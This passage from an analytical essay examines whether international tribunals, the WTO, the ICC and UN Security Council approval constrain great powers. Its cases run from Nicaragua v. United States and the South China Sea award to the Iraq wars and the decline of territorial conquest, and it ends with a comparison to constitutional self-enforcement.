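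## What happens when a tribunal rules against a great power?

How a government responds to losing a case is a better test of constraint than its general compliance record. A government that fights a case and loses usually wanted to do what the tribunal forbade, so its later compliance is harder to attribute to an undemanding rule. The following five disputes had very different outcomes.

| Dispute | What the tribunal decided | What the state did at once | What it did later | What it paid |
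|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua against the United States, 1986 | Stop the unlawful use of force and pay reparations | Rejected the judgment and vetoed calls to comply | Funded the rebels' war until 1988 | Nothing |
| Philippines against China, 2016 | China's claim to most of the South China Sea has no legal basis | Rejected the award | Kept its bases and its control of Scarborough Shoal | Nothing |
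| Netherlands against Russia, 2013–17 | Free a ship and its crew, then pay about €5.4 million | Denied the tribunals' authority | Freed both, and settled in 2019 | €2.7 million |
| European Union and others against the United States over steel, 2003 | Bring the tariffs into line with WTO rules | Ended the tariffs within a month | Left them off until 2018 | Nothing for past harm |
| Brazil against the United States over cotton, 2005 | Withdraw some subsidies and end the harm from others | Ended one subsidy | Kept most of the rest and paid Brazil | Nearly $800 million |

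### Rulings that great powers rejected

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the ICJ on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that its standing acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction would not cover Central American disputes for two years. But it had promised six months' notice when it accepted, so the Court went ahead with the case. The United States then stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its standing acceptance altogether.

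An American reservation limited the law that the judges could use. The summary of the ICJ's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* reports that they decided by eleven votes to four that they had to respect the reservation, which ruled out treaties such as the UN Charter. They still found against the United States under unwritten customary law. The United States vetoed two Security Council resolutions calling for compliance, and Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year.

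Congress ended military aid to the Contras in 1988, but this followed a scandal over secret funding for them and coincided with regional peace talks, so there is little reason to credit the Court. After the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election, Nicaragua's assembly passed a law to protect the claim to compensation, according to the magazine Revista Envío. The new government wanted American aid and dropped the case in 1991.

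The United States could still face cases under treaties it had signed earlier. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* describes two cases involving foreigners on death row whom American officials had not told of their right to contact their consulates. In 1999 Arizona executed Walter LaGrand, a German, although the Court had ordered a delay. In 2004 the Court told the United States to review the cases of a group of Mexicans. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to obey, but the US Supreme Court held that he lacked the power to do so, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, in 2008. By then the United States had withdrawn from the agreement that let the Court hear such cases. It also ended a 1955 treaty with Iran after the Court issued an order under it in 2018. The United States would probably not have left these agreements if the rulings had been no burden. But leaving was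 easy, so the burden it avoided may have been small too.

China refused to take part in the case the Philippines brought against it in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. As Teng-Westergaard (2026) recounts in *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*, the tribunal found no legal basis for the "nine-dash line" that China uses to claim most of the South China Sea. It also held that Mischief Reef and Subi Reef, which are naturally under water at high tide, give China no claim to the waters around them. The *Legal Vigilance Notice* from PACOM, the American military command for the region, lists both reefs among China's largest artificial-island bases.

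China still controls Scarborough Shoal, inside the zone where the Philippines has the rights to fish and drill, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippines marks 10 years since historic South China Sea court ruling* (2026). Chinese ships have blocked Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them. VERA Files' *The South China Sea Award at 10* mentions reports of new dredging at Antelope Reef, which is in the Paracel Islands, an area the case did not cover. China did let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, as the award implied it should. But this came just after Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte visited Beijing and offered to set the award aside, so a bargain explains the change at least as well as the award does.

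China has also punished some people who rely on the law. Collinson (2026) reports that in 2025 China barred Francis Tolentino, the main author of a Philippine law on maritime zones, from its territory. In February 2026 it barred sixteen officials of a small municipality that had declared China's ambassador unwelcome.

Bautista and Arugay, in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail*, accept that China plainly did not comply, but argue that the award still helped make the law of the sea the main framework for disputes in the region. Fourteen governments, including the United States, reaffirmed the award in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary* (2026). Such support may help the Philippines find partners, but in ten years the award has not made China give up anything it holds.

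Russia's response to the *Arctic Sunrise* case was less absolute. In September 2013 Russian agents seized the Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship after a protest at an oil platform and arrested all thirty people aboard. In November the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release them and the ship in return for a bank guarantee. Russia denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction, but it freed the crew in December under an amnesty and returned the ship after eleven months, as DutchNews.nl reports. The amnesty also covered other prisoners and came shortly before Russia hosted the Winter Olympics, so the order may not have been the reason for the crew's release.

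A separate arbitration panel then awarded damages. The items in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's announcement add up to about €5.4 million, including €600,000 for the wrongful arrest, prosecution and detention of the crew. Russia refused to pay, and in April 2018 its foreign ministry still named the case among the issues that "overshadowed" relations with the Netherlands, according to UiT's *Settlement of the dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (2019). A year later the two governments settled, and Rappler reported that Russia was expected to pay €2.7 million. Raam op Rusland's *Russian-Dutch settlement on Arctic Sunrise is a recognition of international law* calls this the first major dispute between them to be resolved since 2013. The sum was trivial for Russia, which probably paid because it wanted better relations, but without the award the Dutch would have had a much weaker claim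 to bargain with.

### Steel tariffs that ended early

The WTO steel case is the strongest example of a ruling that changed what a great power did. In March 2002 President Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of imported steel, relying on the escape clause for import surges. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained that the United States had not met the clause's conditions. A panel agreed in July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld its main conclusion on 10 November. The EU planned extra duties from 15 December on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including Florida citrus juice and other goods from states that would matter in the 2004 presidential election. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, more than a year early.

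American companies that used steel had opposed the tariffs from the start. A study they commissioned attributed 200,000 lost jobs to higher steel prices, though a government review in September 2003 estimated a much lower net cost to the economy. Their pressure probably made Bush more willing to lift the tariffs, but he had heard their complaints for twenty months and had the review for more than two, and he acted only when retaliation was eleven days away. Bush said that the tariffs had achieved their purpose and that economic conditions had changed, which may have been partly true but doesn't explain why he acted when he did.

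The ruling's effect is harder to separate from that of the threatened retaliation, because the EU had tied the timing of most of its duties to the ruling. Its regulation delayed them until March 2005, when the American tariffs were due to expire anyway, or until just after a WTO ruling if that came sooner. The ruling therefore brought the threatened duties forward by more than a year. It also made the EU's duties lawful, so the United States could not easily justify answering them with more of its own. But the size of the threat came from the European market.

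A later steel dispute roughly shows what retaliation does without a timely ruling. In 2018 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on steel, citing national security. The EU retaliated within about three months, again choosing politically sensitive goods such as motorcycles and bourbon, but the tariffs stayed. WTO panels ruled against them only in December 2022, and the United States rejected the findings and appealed to an Appellate Body that had no members. The contrast suggests that the ruling mattered in 2003, but the comparison is weak because Trump was far more committed to tariffs than Bush had been.

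Even in 2003, the WTO's effect was limited. The United States kept its unlawful steel tariffs for twenty months and owed foreign steelmakers nothing for that period, because the WTO does not award damages.

### Paying Brazil to keep cotton subsidies

Brazil won its WTO case against American cotton subsidies in 2005. The United States soon ended a programme that paid mills and exporters to buy American cotton, but it kept its main payments to growers. In 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate, and Brazil calculated that it could impose about $830 million in retaliation in 2010. Taxing that many American goods would have hurt Brazilian buyers too. But the arbitrators also let Brazil suspend some American patents and copyrights, a threat that hurt Brazil less and worried influential American companies.

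In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers so that it could keep subsidising its own. The payment was about a twentieth of what it had been spending on cotton subsidies each year when the dispute began. The United States settled the case in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million. Congress replaced the disputed payments to American growers with subsidised insurance that year, then made cotton eligible for its general crop payments again in 2018.

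The results differed partly because Brazil has a smaller market and partly because Bush could end the steel tariffs by himself, while only Congress could rewrite the farm laws. Still, Brazil got a substantial sum from the United States that it would hardly have received without the WTO. The case shows that an institution can make a powerful state pay for a violation without getting it to end the violation.

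### How typical are these cases?

Most rulings attract much less attention and much more compliance. Bruce Wilson, a former head of the WTO's legal division, reported in 2007 that governments that lost cases almost always said they would comply, and that most had done so. The economist Chad Bown studied trade disputes from 1973 to 1998 and found that governments opened their markets more when the complainant could do more damage by retaliating. So compliance is good on average, but better when the complainant has a large market.

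Studies of the ICJ also find that open defiance is rare. The list of cases from the ICJ and its predecessor in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* suggests that states are very likely to carry out rulings on these issues, even when they are not rich democracies. But compliance is harder to judge than this suggests. *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson 2004) cites the Court's registrar, who warned that official declarations may not reflect what states actually do.

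Webb finds a more mixed record in the short term. Among twenty final judgments over about a decade, she counts five with full compliance, four with partial compliance and four with none. Another five required nothing of the parties. The four cases of noncompliance include rulings against two powerful states, Japan over whaling and the United States over Iranian assets. Some of these states may still comply. Libya first rejected a 1994 ruling that gave a disputed strip of land to Chad, then reportedly withdrew its troops within months.

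Selection effects also make the average hard to interpret. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) reports the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that states may bring only disputes that are easy to resolve. Paulson found that states willing to appear before the Court were also more likely to comply. The United States, China and Russia refused to take part when the tribunals heard the main arguments in the first three cases above. Aloysius Llamzon, whose study Webb discusses, suggests that compliance improved after the Nicaragua case largely because the Court became more careful about which cases it accepted. If he is right, American defiance helped improve the compliance record by making the Court more cautious.

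Temporary orders, which the Court issues while a case is in progress, have a much worse compliance record. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, write that compliance with final judgments remains strong, but Myanmar, Russia and Israel have largely ignored recent temporary orders. Such orders often reach governments in the middle of a war, when they have the most to lose by obeying. Garay and colleagues also note that the Security Council has never enforced one of the Court's judgments.

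### Emptying the appeal court

A powerful state that dislikes a tribunal's rulings can also stop the tribunal from working. The Appellate Body has seven seats, which WTO members fill by consensus, and at least three must be filled for it to hear an appeal. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* dates the American block on appointments to 2017 and lists the cotton ruling among the grievances behind it. The United States waited for the sitting members' terms to end. According to the EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019.

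Trump began the block on appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the Biden administration did not lift it, as Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. The United States says it has identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body overstepping its powers between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO. Some trade lawyers share parts of this complaint. But the United States already had a say in any change to the rules, and by leaving the Appellate Body without members, it also freed itself from rulings unrelated to those examples.

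In February 2026, the United States blocked the ruling against its clean-energy tax credits by appealing to the Appellate Body, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments to that body for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Brazil now faces this problem in a new case. In November it asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, and the United States objected. A government can delay a panel in this way only once, so Brazil can probably get a hearing. But if it wins, the United States can appeal, and Brazil may never reach the stage that gave it leverage in the cotton dispute.

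The United States can no longer count on binding WTO rulings either. In 2023 a WTO panel upheld its complaint about Chinese retaliatory tariffs, and China blocked the ruling by appealing. Because its market is so large, the United States can often retaliate without the WTO's permission, so it probably loses less from the lack of binding rulings than most states do.

Some other WTO members have partly made up for the loss of appeals by joining an interim arrangement that provides arbitration instead. It binds only those who join, and the United States has not. WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final. The United States kept blocking Appellate Body appointments during these talks. Kanth (2026), in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, took this as a sign that the United States might also be inflexible about wider reform.

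### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States has gone further against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which is separate from the ICJ and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States, China and Russia are not among its 125 member states. The ICC can still prosecute their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory, and the United States wants it to give up that power, as van den Berg (2026) explains in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*.

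American sanctions first targeted individuals. By November 2026 they covered thirteen current and former court staff, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026). On 9 October the United States announced sanctions on the court itself. *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece". The new sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and people who provide services to the court. Three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

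In November 2026 ICC judges closed the part of an investigation in Afghanistan that could have involved American troops. The closure does not prove that American sanctions worked, because prosecutors had already set that line of inquiry aside in 2021, and the judges said prosecutors had not shown they could investigate it effectively, according to The Express Tribune's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026). The prosecutors have appealed. Earlier American pressure may still have had some influence, because the first Trump administration had imposed sanctions on Fatou Bensouda, then the chief prosecutor, in 2020.

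American sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) count against the strict realist view that institutions have no effect of their own, because the United States would have little reason to attack a court that could not affect it or its allies. An ICC arrest warrant makes it risky for a leader to visit any of the court's 125 member states, and the court has issued warrants for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In November Donald Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, called for an end to the court's jurisdiction over sitting heads of state.

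The members have not agreed to this. On 7 December they voted unanimously to form a group of up to eleven states to negotiate over the sanctions, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). The group cannot make decisions for the other members, and the resolution reaffirmed the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Van den Berg reports that several diplomats have said privately that members could clarify how this power applies to leaders of non-member states. If members narrow the power before April, the United States will have changed the court's rules without being a member.

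## Do institutions restrain powerful states from using force?

Realists expect institutions to matter least in decisions about war, because leaders who go to war usually say that something vital is at stake. The Security Council cannot order a permanent member to stop fighting, because that member can veto the order. Yet the United States got the Council or NATO to endorse nearly every intervention it undertook between 1990 and the mid-2000s, according to Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs*. In *Securing Approval*, Chapman (2011) presents this as a puzzle for realists, since governments work hard to get approval even though states that act without it rarely suffer sanctions. The two American wars against Iraq give some idea of how much approval matters.

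### Iraq with and without approval

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Over the next four months the Council passed twelve resolutions on the crisis. The last, Resolution 678, authorised "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, but it never agreed that force should follow. The United States, Britain and Spain could not find nine votes for a further resolution, and France said it would veto one. The three countries withdrew their draft on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later.

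| | 1990–91 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Authorised force | Did not authorise force |
| Allied forces | Almost forty countries sent personnel | Britain sent about 46,000 troops for the invasion, Australia about 2,000 and Poland a small unit |
| Bases | Saudi Arabia hosted the main force, and American aircraft attacked from Turkey | Kuwait hosted the ground force, and Turkey refused to let one in |
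| Foreign money | $54 billion towards an American bill of about $61 billion | Very little for the invasion |
| Public support | About 70 per cent of Western Europeans | 19 per cent of Europeans |

The table probably overstates the value of a Council resolution, because the wars differed in other ways. In 1990 Iraq had annexed Kuwait, whereas in 2003 the United States set out to overthrow a government over weapons that turned out not to exist. A state that thought the second war unjustified had the same reason to withhold its vote and its help, so much of the gap would probably have appeared without the Council.

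By Thompson's figures, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates supplied about $37 billion of the $54 billion, and all three had good reason to fear Iraq. Japan and Germany supplied nearly all the rest, about $16 billion. Iraq did not threaten them, and their governments got around constitutional and cultural barriers to supporting a war by presenting it as a UN effort. UN approval probably mattered much more to the Japanese and German contributions than to those of the Gulf states.

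Thompson argues that approval was still a cause of the support, not just a sign of it. By November 1990, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made a Council resolution a condition of backing an attack. Some may have been bargaining, but most preferred to continue with sanctions and diplomacy, and even King Fahd of Saudi Arabia had at first strongly resisted American help.

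Turkey offers the closest comparison. On 1 March 2003, a motion in its parliament to let 62,000 American troops invade Iraq from the north fell three votes short. A Turkish diplomat later told Thompson that a UN resolution would have given the government "something to work with domestically" and would have swayed opinion enough for Turkey to provide the base. Diplomats have reasons to blame a missing resolution for their government's defeat, but with a margin of three votes, even a small effect on opinion could have changed the result. The United States then had to invade almost entirely from the south, but still took Baghdad within three weeks.

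Polls from January 2003 come closer to holding the war fixed, because they asked about the same invasion with and without UN approval. Thompson reports that the prospect of approval raised support by 30 to 50 per cent in most EU countries and by 29 per cent in India. But people risk nothing by telling a pollster they would support a hypothetical war. In October 1990, 75 per cent of the French approved of using force against Iraq, but a few weeks later only 42 per cent approved of France taking part.

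In October 2003 the Council unanimously authorised a multinational force to help secure occupied Iraq, but its approval brought little help. France, Germany and Russia voted in favour but announced that they would send neither troops nor more money. This is an imperfect test of whether approval brings support, because the occupation was already going badly and the vote did not endorse the original invasion. It does suggest that approval makes it easier for governments to take part if they already see some reason to, but does little to persuade the others.

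### Why ask, if nobody can stop you?

Political scientists have offered three main accounts of what approval does for a state that could act alone. In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize...*, Voeten (2005) argues that the Council's approval settles what other governments will tolerate. These governments want to limit American power without losing the benefits of cooperating with the United States, and resisting it alone would hurt them without changing anything. Suppose five governments dislike a planned war. A government that resists alone loses 4 in American goodwill and changes nothing. If at least three resist, the Americans scale the war down and each resister gains 2. A government should therefore resist only if it expects at least two others to do so. A public vote in the Council helps each government guess what the others will do.

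The way the Council works fits Voeten's account. Chapman notes that the Council's members decide by political interest and rarely by precedent, so other governments can hardly be treating its votes as legal judgments. The Kosovo war also fits the account. NATO bombed Serbian forces in 1999 without a mandate, but the Council then voted twelve to three against a Russian draft demanding a halt. Governments could see that most of the Council tolerated the war, and the United States faced no serious sanctions. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is harder for Voeten's account to explain. Most of the Council plainly did not tolerate the invasion, and the governments that opposed it withheld help but made no joint effort to punish it.

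Thompson looks at what a powerful state gives up by asking the Security Council for approval. In a hypothetical example, one president wants only to free Kuwait and another wants to dominate the Gulf. By going to the Council, the first president would lose 2 through delay and haggling and gain 5 in foreign help. The second would lose 12, because the Council would rule out most of what he wants. Only the first has reason to go, so foreign leaders can infer from the request which president they are facing. Going to a coalition of like-minded allies would send a much weaker signal, since it would impose few limits.

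Working through the Security Council in 1990 delayed and restricted the American use of force against Iraq. The Council imposed a trade embargo on 6 August, but American and British warships let cargoes through for weeks while the Soviet Union held up permission to stop them. The Council gave that permission on 25 August, on stricter terms than the Americans wanted. The war could then begin only after a deadline announced in advance, a compromise between the prompt date Washington preferred and the Soviet proposal of 31 January. Thompson concedes that moving the army into position took part of this time anyway, but he thinks the wait was weeks longer than the military needed.

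The most important limit was on the war's aims. After driving Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush did not march on Baghdad, although polls before the war had shown that Americans wanted Saddam Hussein removed. He later wrote that an occupation would have gone far beyond the UN resolutions. His decision is the best evidence that the Council changed what a superpower did in a war, but that evidence comes largely from Bush and people close to him. Thompson acknowledges that he also feared the burden of an occupation and a power vacuum in the region, and either fear might have stopped him. The signal also could not guarantee later American restraint, and in 2003 the United States and Britain cited Resolution 678 itself as part of their legal case for invading.

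Chapman thinks approval matters because it informs voters. Most people know little about a distant crisis and expect their own leaders to exaggerate the case for war. An endorsement from a body whose members often disagree with the United States gives them a reason to think the war is sensible. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter 2004) examined militarised disputes from 1945 to 2001 and found that the Council's support raised a president's approval rating by up to 9 points. Other UN actions and the backing of regional organisations had no significant effect.

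Chapman (2009) ran a more specific test in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*. He found that presidents gained more public support from a Security Council endorsement when the permanent members' foreign policy preferences were further from America's. This fits the idea that voters treat an endorsement as information, since every endorsement should have counted equally if they simply revered the UN. But the Council backed few American uses of force in those years, so the estimates rest on a small number of cases. Presidents may also have won the Council's approval mainly for wars that would have been popular anyway. The theory is weaker than the data, because Chapman's original mathematical model may not imply the relationship he drew from it.

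Thompson doubts that Bush sought UN approval in 1990 mainly because of voters at home, since Bush was prepared to fight without majority support or a vote in Congress. He applies the argument about voters to foreign publics instead, whose governments needed a way to justify helping. President Mitterrand told the Americans that self-defence under the Charter was a sound legal basis for war, but that 55 million French people were not international lawyers.

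The model in *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics* (Fang 2008) implies that a leader with a private agenda can be forced to consult an institution and behave like a leader without such an agenda. The article opens with George W. Bush's request for a resolution on Iraq, which fits only the first part of that claim. He asked despite a large risk of refusal, but invaded when he failed to get approval. About seven in ten Americans supported the war as it began, so the lack of approval did not turn voters against him in time to stop the invasion.

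The three accounts are hard to tell apart, because each predicts more foreign support after a yes vote. They also agree, and realists can accept, that approval is valuable to a strong state only if the state wants something from others, such as bases, money or votes.

### Why did conquest become rarer?

Even a state that goes to war without permission may hold back from annexing what it captures. In 2001 the political scientist Mark Zacher described a "territorial integrity norm", a shared expectation that states should not use force to change borders. By his count, land changed hands in about 80 per cent of wars over territory in the three centuries before 1946, and in about 30 per cent between 1946 and 2000. He found no case after 1976 of a state successfully expanding its territory by force.

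In *The Internationalists* (2017), the American legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro count about one conquest every ten months from 1816 to 1928, and about one every four years after 1948. The land taken in an average year fell by 95 per cent, and a typical state's risk of being conquered fell from 1.33 to 0.17 per cent a year. They credit the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which most states of the time renounced war, and the later refusal to recognise conquests as lawful.

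The timing is a problem for Hathaway and Shapiro's argument that the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact reduced conquest. Germany, Italy and Japan all joined the pact and then conquered vast territories. Hathaway and Shapiro respond that the victors of the Second World War returned most of the land seized since 1928, although the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states and eastern Poland. Conquest fell steeply after 1945, when much else in world politics had also changed.

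It was also narrower than Zacher thought. Using fuller data, Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then occupied large areas. Now they more often seize a small area and hope that the victim won't fight for it, as China did when it occupied Mischief Reef in 1995.

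Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that neither a territory's resources nor its population explains most seizures. They think officers often drive seizures because being seen to take territory helps their military careers. If they are right, a rule about borders has to restrain ambitious officers as well as national strategy.

Small seizures may reflect fear of starting a war more than respect for borders. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) argues that the territorial integrity norm does not adequately explain how states' behavior has changed, because declarations of war and peace treaties have declined too. Unlike a rule against moving borders, a rule against war gives governments a reason to stop declaring it, since a declaration openly admits that they are breaking the rule.

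Nuclear weapons are the most obvious rival explanation. They appeared in the same year as the UN Charter, so we cannot separate their effects by timing. They probably explain much of the peace among the great powers and their allies, but they explain much less about borders in Africa and Latin America, where most states have had neither a bomb nor a nuclear protector. Britain's nuclear weapons also did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falklands in 1982.

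Annexation may have declined because trade made land less worth taking. A modern economy depends on skilled people and foreign suppliers, both of which an invader can easily lose, and buying oil is usually cheaper than conquering it. But European countries went to war in 1914 even though their economies were closely linked, and Iraq still invaded Kuwait for its oil in 1990. Another possible explanation is that nationalism has made foreign populations harder to rule, which would also explain the end of colonial empires.

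*The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, yet the borders did not change, even though American forces held the ground. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the United States took no territory, since neither country had nuclear weapons. But the United States wanted friendly governments and had no use for the land, so the norm against conquest may not have been what restrained it. Norms, nuclear weapons, trade and nationalism all discourage conquest, and the counts of conquests cannot show how much each contributed.

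### The wars since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an attempt to conquer a whole country, which had become rare. The day after it began, eleven Security Council members voted to condemn it, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft resolution. The General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it cannot give binding orders on war and peace. In September 2022 Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions and vetoed a draft resolution against the annexation.

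Russia kept fighting in Ukraine despite heavy sanctions. The United States, the European Union and their partners froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, cut major Russian banks off from international payments and restricted technology exports to the country.

American support for the rule then weakened. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against an Assembly resolution that blamed Russia for the war. The resolution passed with only 93 votes. On the same day the Council adopted an American text that called for a swift end to the war without naming an aggressor.

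On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela, seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to stand trial. The UN Security Council had not authorised the operation, and it adopted no resolution at its emergency meeting two days later. Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* recounts that the United States and Israel then launched coordinated strikes on Iran, again without authorisation. In September the Council on Foreign Relations described the Security Council as paralysed over Iran, Gaza and Ukraine. Thompson's 2006 claim that intervention without some effort to gain approval was "virtually obsolete" no longer holds.

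The same American government did go to the Council when it needed other countries' soldiers. Its plan for Gaza depended on a foreign stabilisation force, and several of the Arab and Muslim governments that might contribute wanted a UN mandate first. In November 2025 the Council approved the plan by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The United States could capture Maduro without foreign troops, so it had less to gain from asking. This contrast supports the three accounts of approval, but it also shows that the incentives they describe give little protection to a country that a superpower can attack alone.

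### Have the rules failed?

The New Indian Express' *Global powers that themselves violate international law sit in Security Council* (2026) quotes a September 2026 warning by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that other countries follow the great powers' example because they expect to escape punishment. Guterres criticised both Russia's invasion and the American action against Iran, as his spokesman pointed out in Arab News' *Frankly Speaking* (2026), but could do no more than criticise in either case.

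Who ends up with the land in Ukraine may matter more than the vetoes. An essay excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) argues that if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory, and especially if other states recognise the transfer, more governments may be tempted to fight wars of conquest. By this reasoning, the rule against conquest can survive a violation unless states generally agree to accept the result.

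Others see the consequences for Russia as a sign that the rule still matters. After the invasion, Russia lost access to its reserves and much of its trade with Europe, and Finland and Sweden gave up their neutrality. But the states that imposed sanctions were mostly American allies, many of which felt threatened themselves. China and India went on buying Russian oil. Russia broke the same rule when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and the General Assembly declared the annexation invalid by 100 votes to 11, yet the sanctions that followed were far milder. The rule was the same in both cases, but the later attack was larger and Western governments saw more danger in it.

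The United States faced nothing similar over Iraq, Venezuela or Iran. The damage Iran inflicts by fighting back is not a penalty for breaking the rule, because a country under attack would fight back even if there were no Charter. On this record, the extra loss *p* from breaking the rule depends heavily on who breaks it. For the United States, it has mainly been the loss of help from others. For Russia, it was much larger but still too small to stop the war. It may yet deter some other government.

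Manulak (2026) is more hopeful. In *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, he argues that the rise of several great powers may let the UN overcome structural barriers that have kept it from providing collective security. Voeten's logic partly supports this, because a state that needs more partners has more reason to care what they will tolerate.

The historical record gives less reason to expect that institutions would restrain powerful states better in a multipolar world. Thompson counts more than two hundred resolutions between 1990 and 2004 under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that covers sanctions and force, compared with seven during the Cold War. Most of the later resolutions dealt with peacekeeping, but the increase came when the United States had no equal. The League of Nations had several great powers and failed. A multipolar world would also leave the veto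 in place, so states could find it harder to act without approval but no easier to get it.

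## If the institution cannot punish, who makes a strong state obey?

Constitutional law, like international law, has no enforcer above the state. A constitution tells a government what it may not do, even though that government commands the army and the police. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) point out in *Law for States* that constitutional lawyers seldom worry about this because they assume that courts enforce the constitution. But a court is part of the state it is supposed to restrain, and it controls neither soldiers nor money. If international law were empty because it lacked an outside enforcer, the American constitution would be empty for the same reason.

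Yet popular American presidents leave office after two terms, and California accepts the same number of senators as Wyoming. James Madison, one of the constitution's main designers, called written rights "parchment barriers" and doubted they would stop a determined majority. He hoped the constitution would enforce itself by giving rival officials a motive to resist each other. Goldsmith and Levinson think international law has to work similarly.

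### How much the comparison proves

The comparison answers one objection to international law, but it does not show that international law works. Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well either kind of law constrains governments. They suspect that many constitutional rules "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening", much as Downs and colleagues suspect that many treaties are shallow. The US Supreme Court has seldom opposed a united national majority. When it resisted President Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, the backlash nearly destroyed it.

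*Law for Leviathan* (Levinson 2024) develops the comparison between constitutional and international law at book length. Levinson cites President Obama's chief counter-terrorism adviser, who said the administration had never found a case in which its legal authorities stopped it from doing something it thought was in the country's best interest. The remark covered both constitutional and international law. A reader could reasonably conclude that constitutions are weaker than they look and still think no better of treaties.

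Many constitutions also fail. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) put the half-life of a democratic constitution at sixteen years. This suggests that the American case is unusual, although some countries replace a constitution for good reasons, so not every replacement is a broken promise. International law probably faces harder conditions. Goldsmith and Levinson note that states differ more in their interests and values than groups within one country do, which makes it harder for states to agree on what counts as a violation.

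The review *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* objects that Levinson judges law by how well it controls people and so confuses authority with coercion. On this view, law mainly gives people the standing to make decisions. This is a fair point about what law is for, but a state can recognise someone's standing to decide and still do what it had planned.

### When two groups resist together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) explains how citizens can hold a ruler to limits that no outsider enforces. If they agree on what counts as a breach and expect each other to resist one, the ruler keeps to the limits out of self-interest. But citizens are in different positions and may not agree on what counts as a breach.

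In an invented example, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and could take 3 from each. A group loses 1 by resisting. A group that resists alone fails, but if both resist, they stop the ruler and remove him from office.

| | Ruler takes 3 from each group | Ruler takes 3 from A and gives 1 to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | A −3, B −3 | A −3, B +1 |
| Only A resists | A −4, B −3 | A −4, B +1 |
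| Both resist | A −1, B −1 | A −1, B −1 |

When the ruler takes from both groups, each should resist if it expects the other to resist, and submit otherwise. The ruler either gains 6 or loses office, depending on what the groups expect of each other.

The ruler is safer if he divides A and B. When he takes 3 from A and gives 1 of it to B, he keeps only 2, but B now loses by helping A. B has a reason to refuse the money only if it looks ahead. Suppose B accepts, and next year the ruler takes 3 from B while A stands aside. B then loses 2 overall, but would have lost only 1 by resisting at the start.

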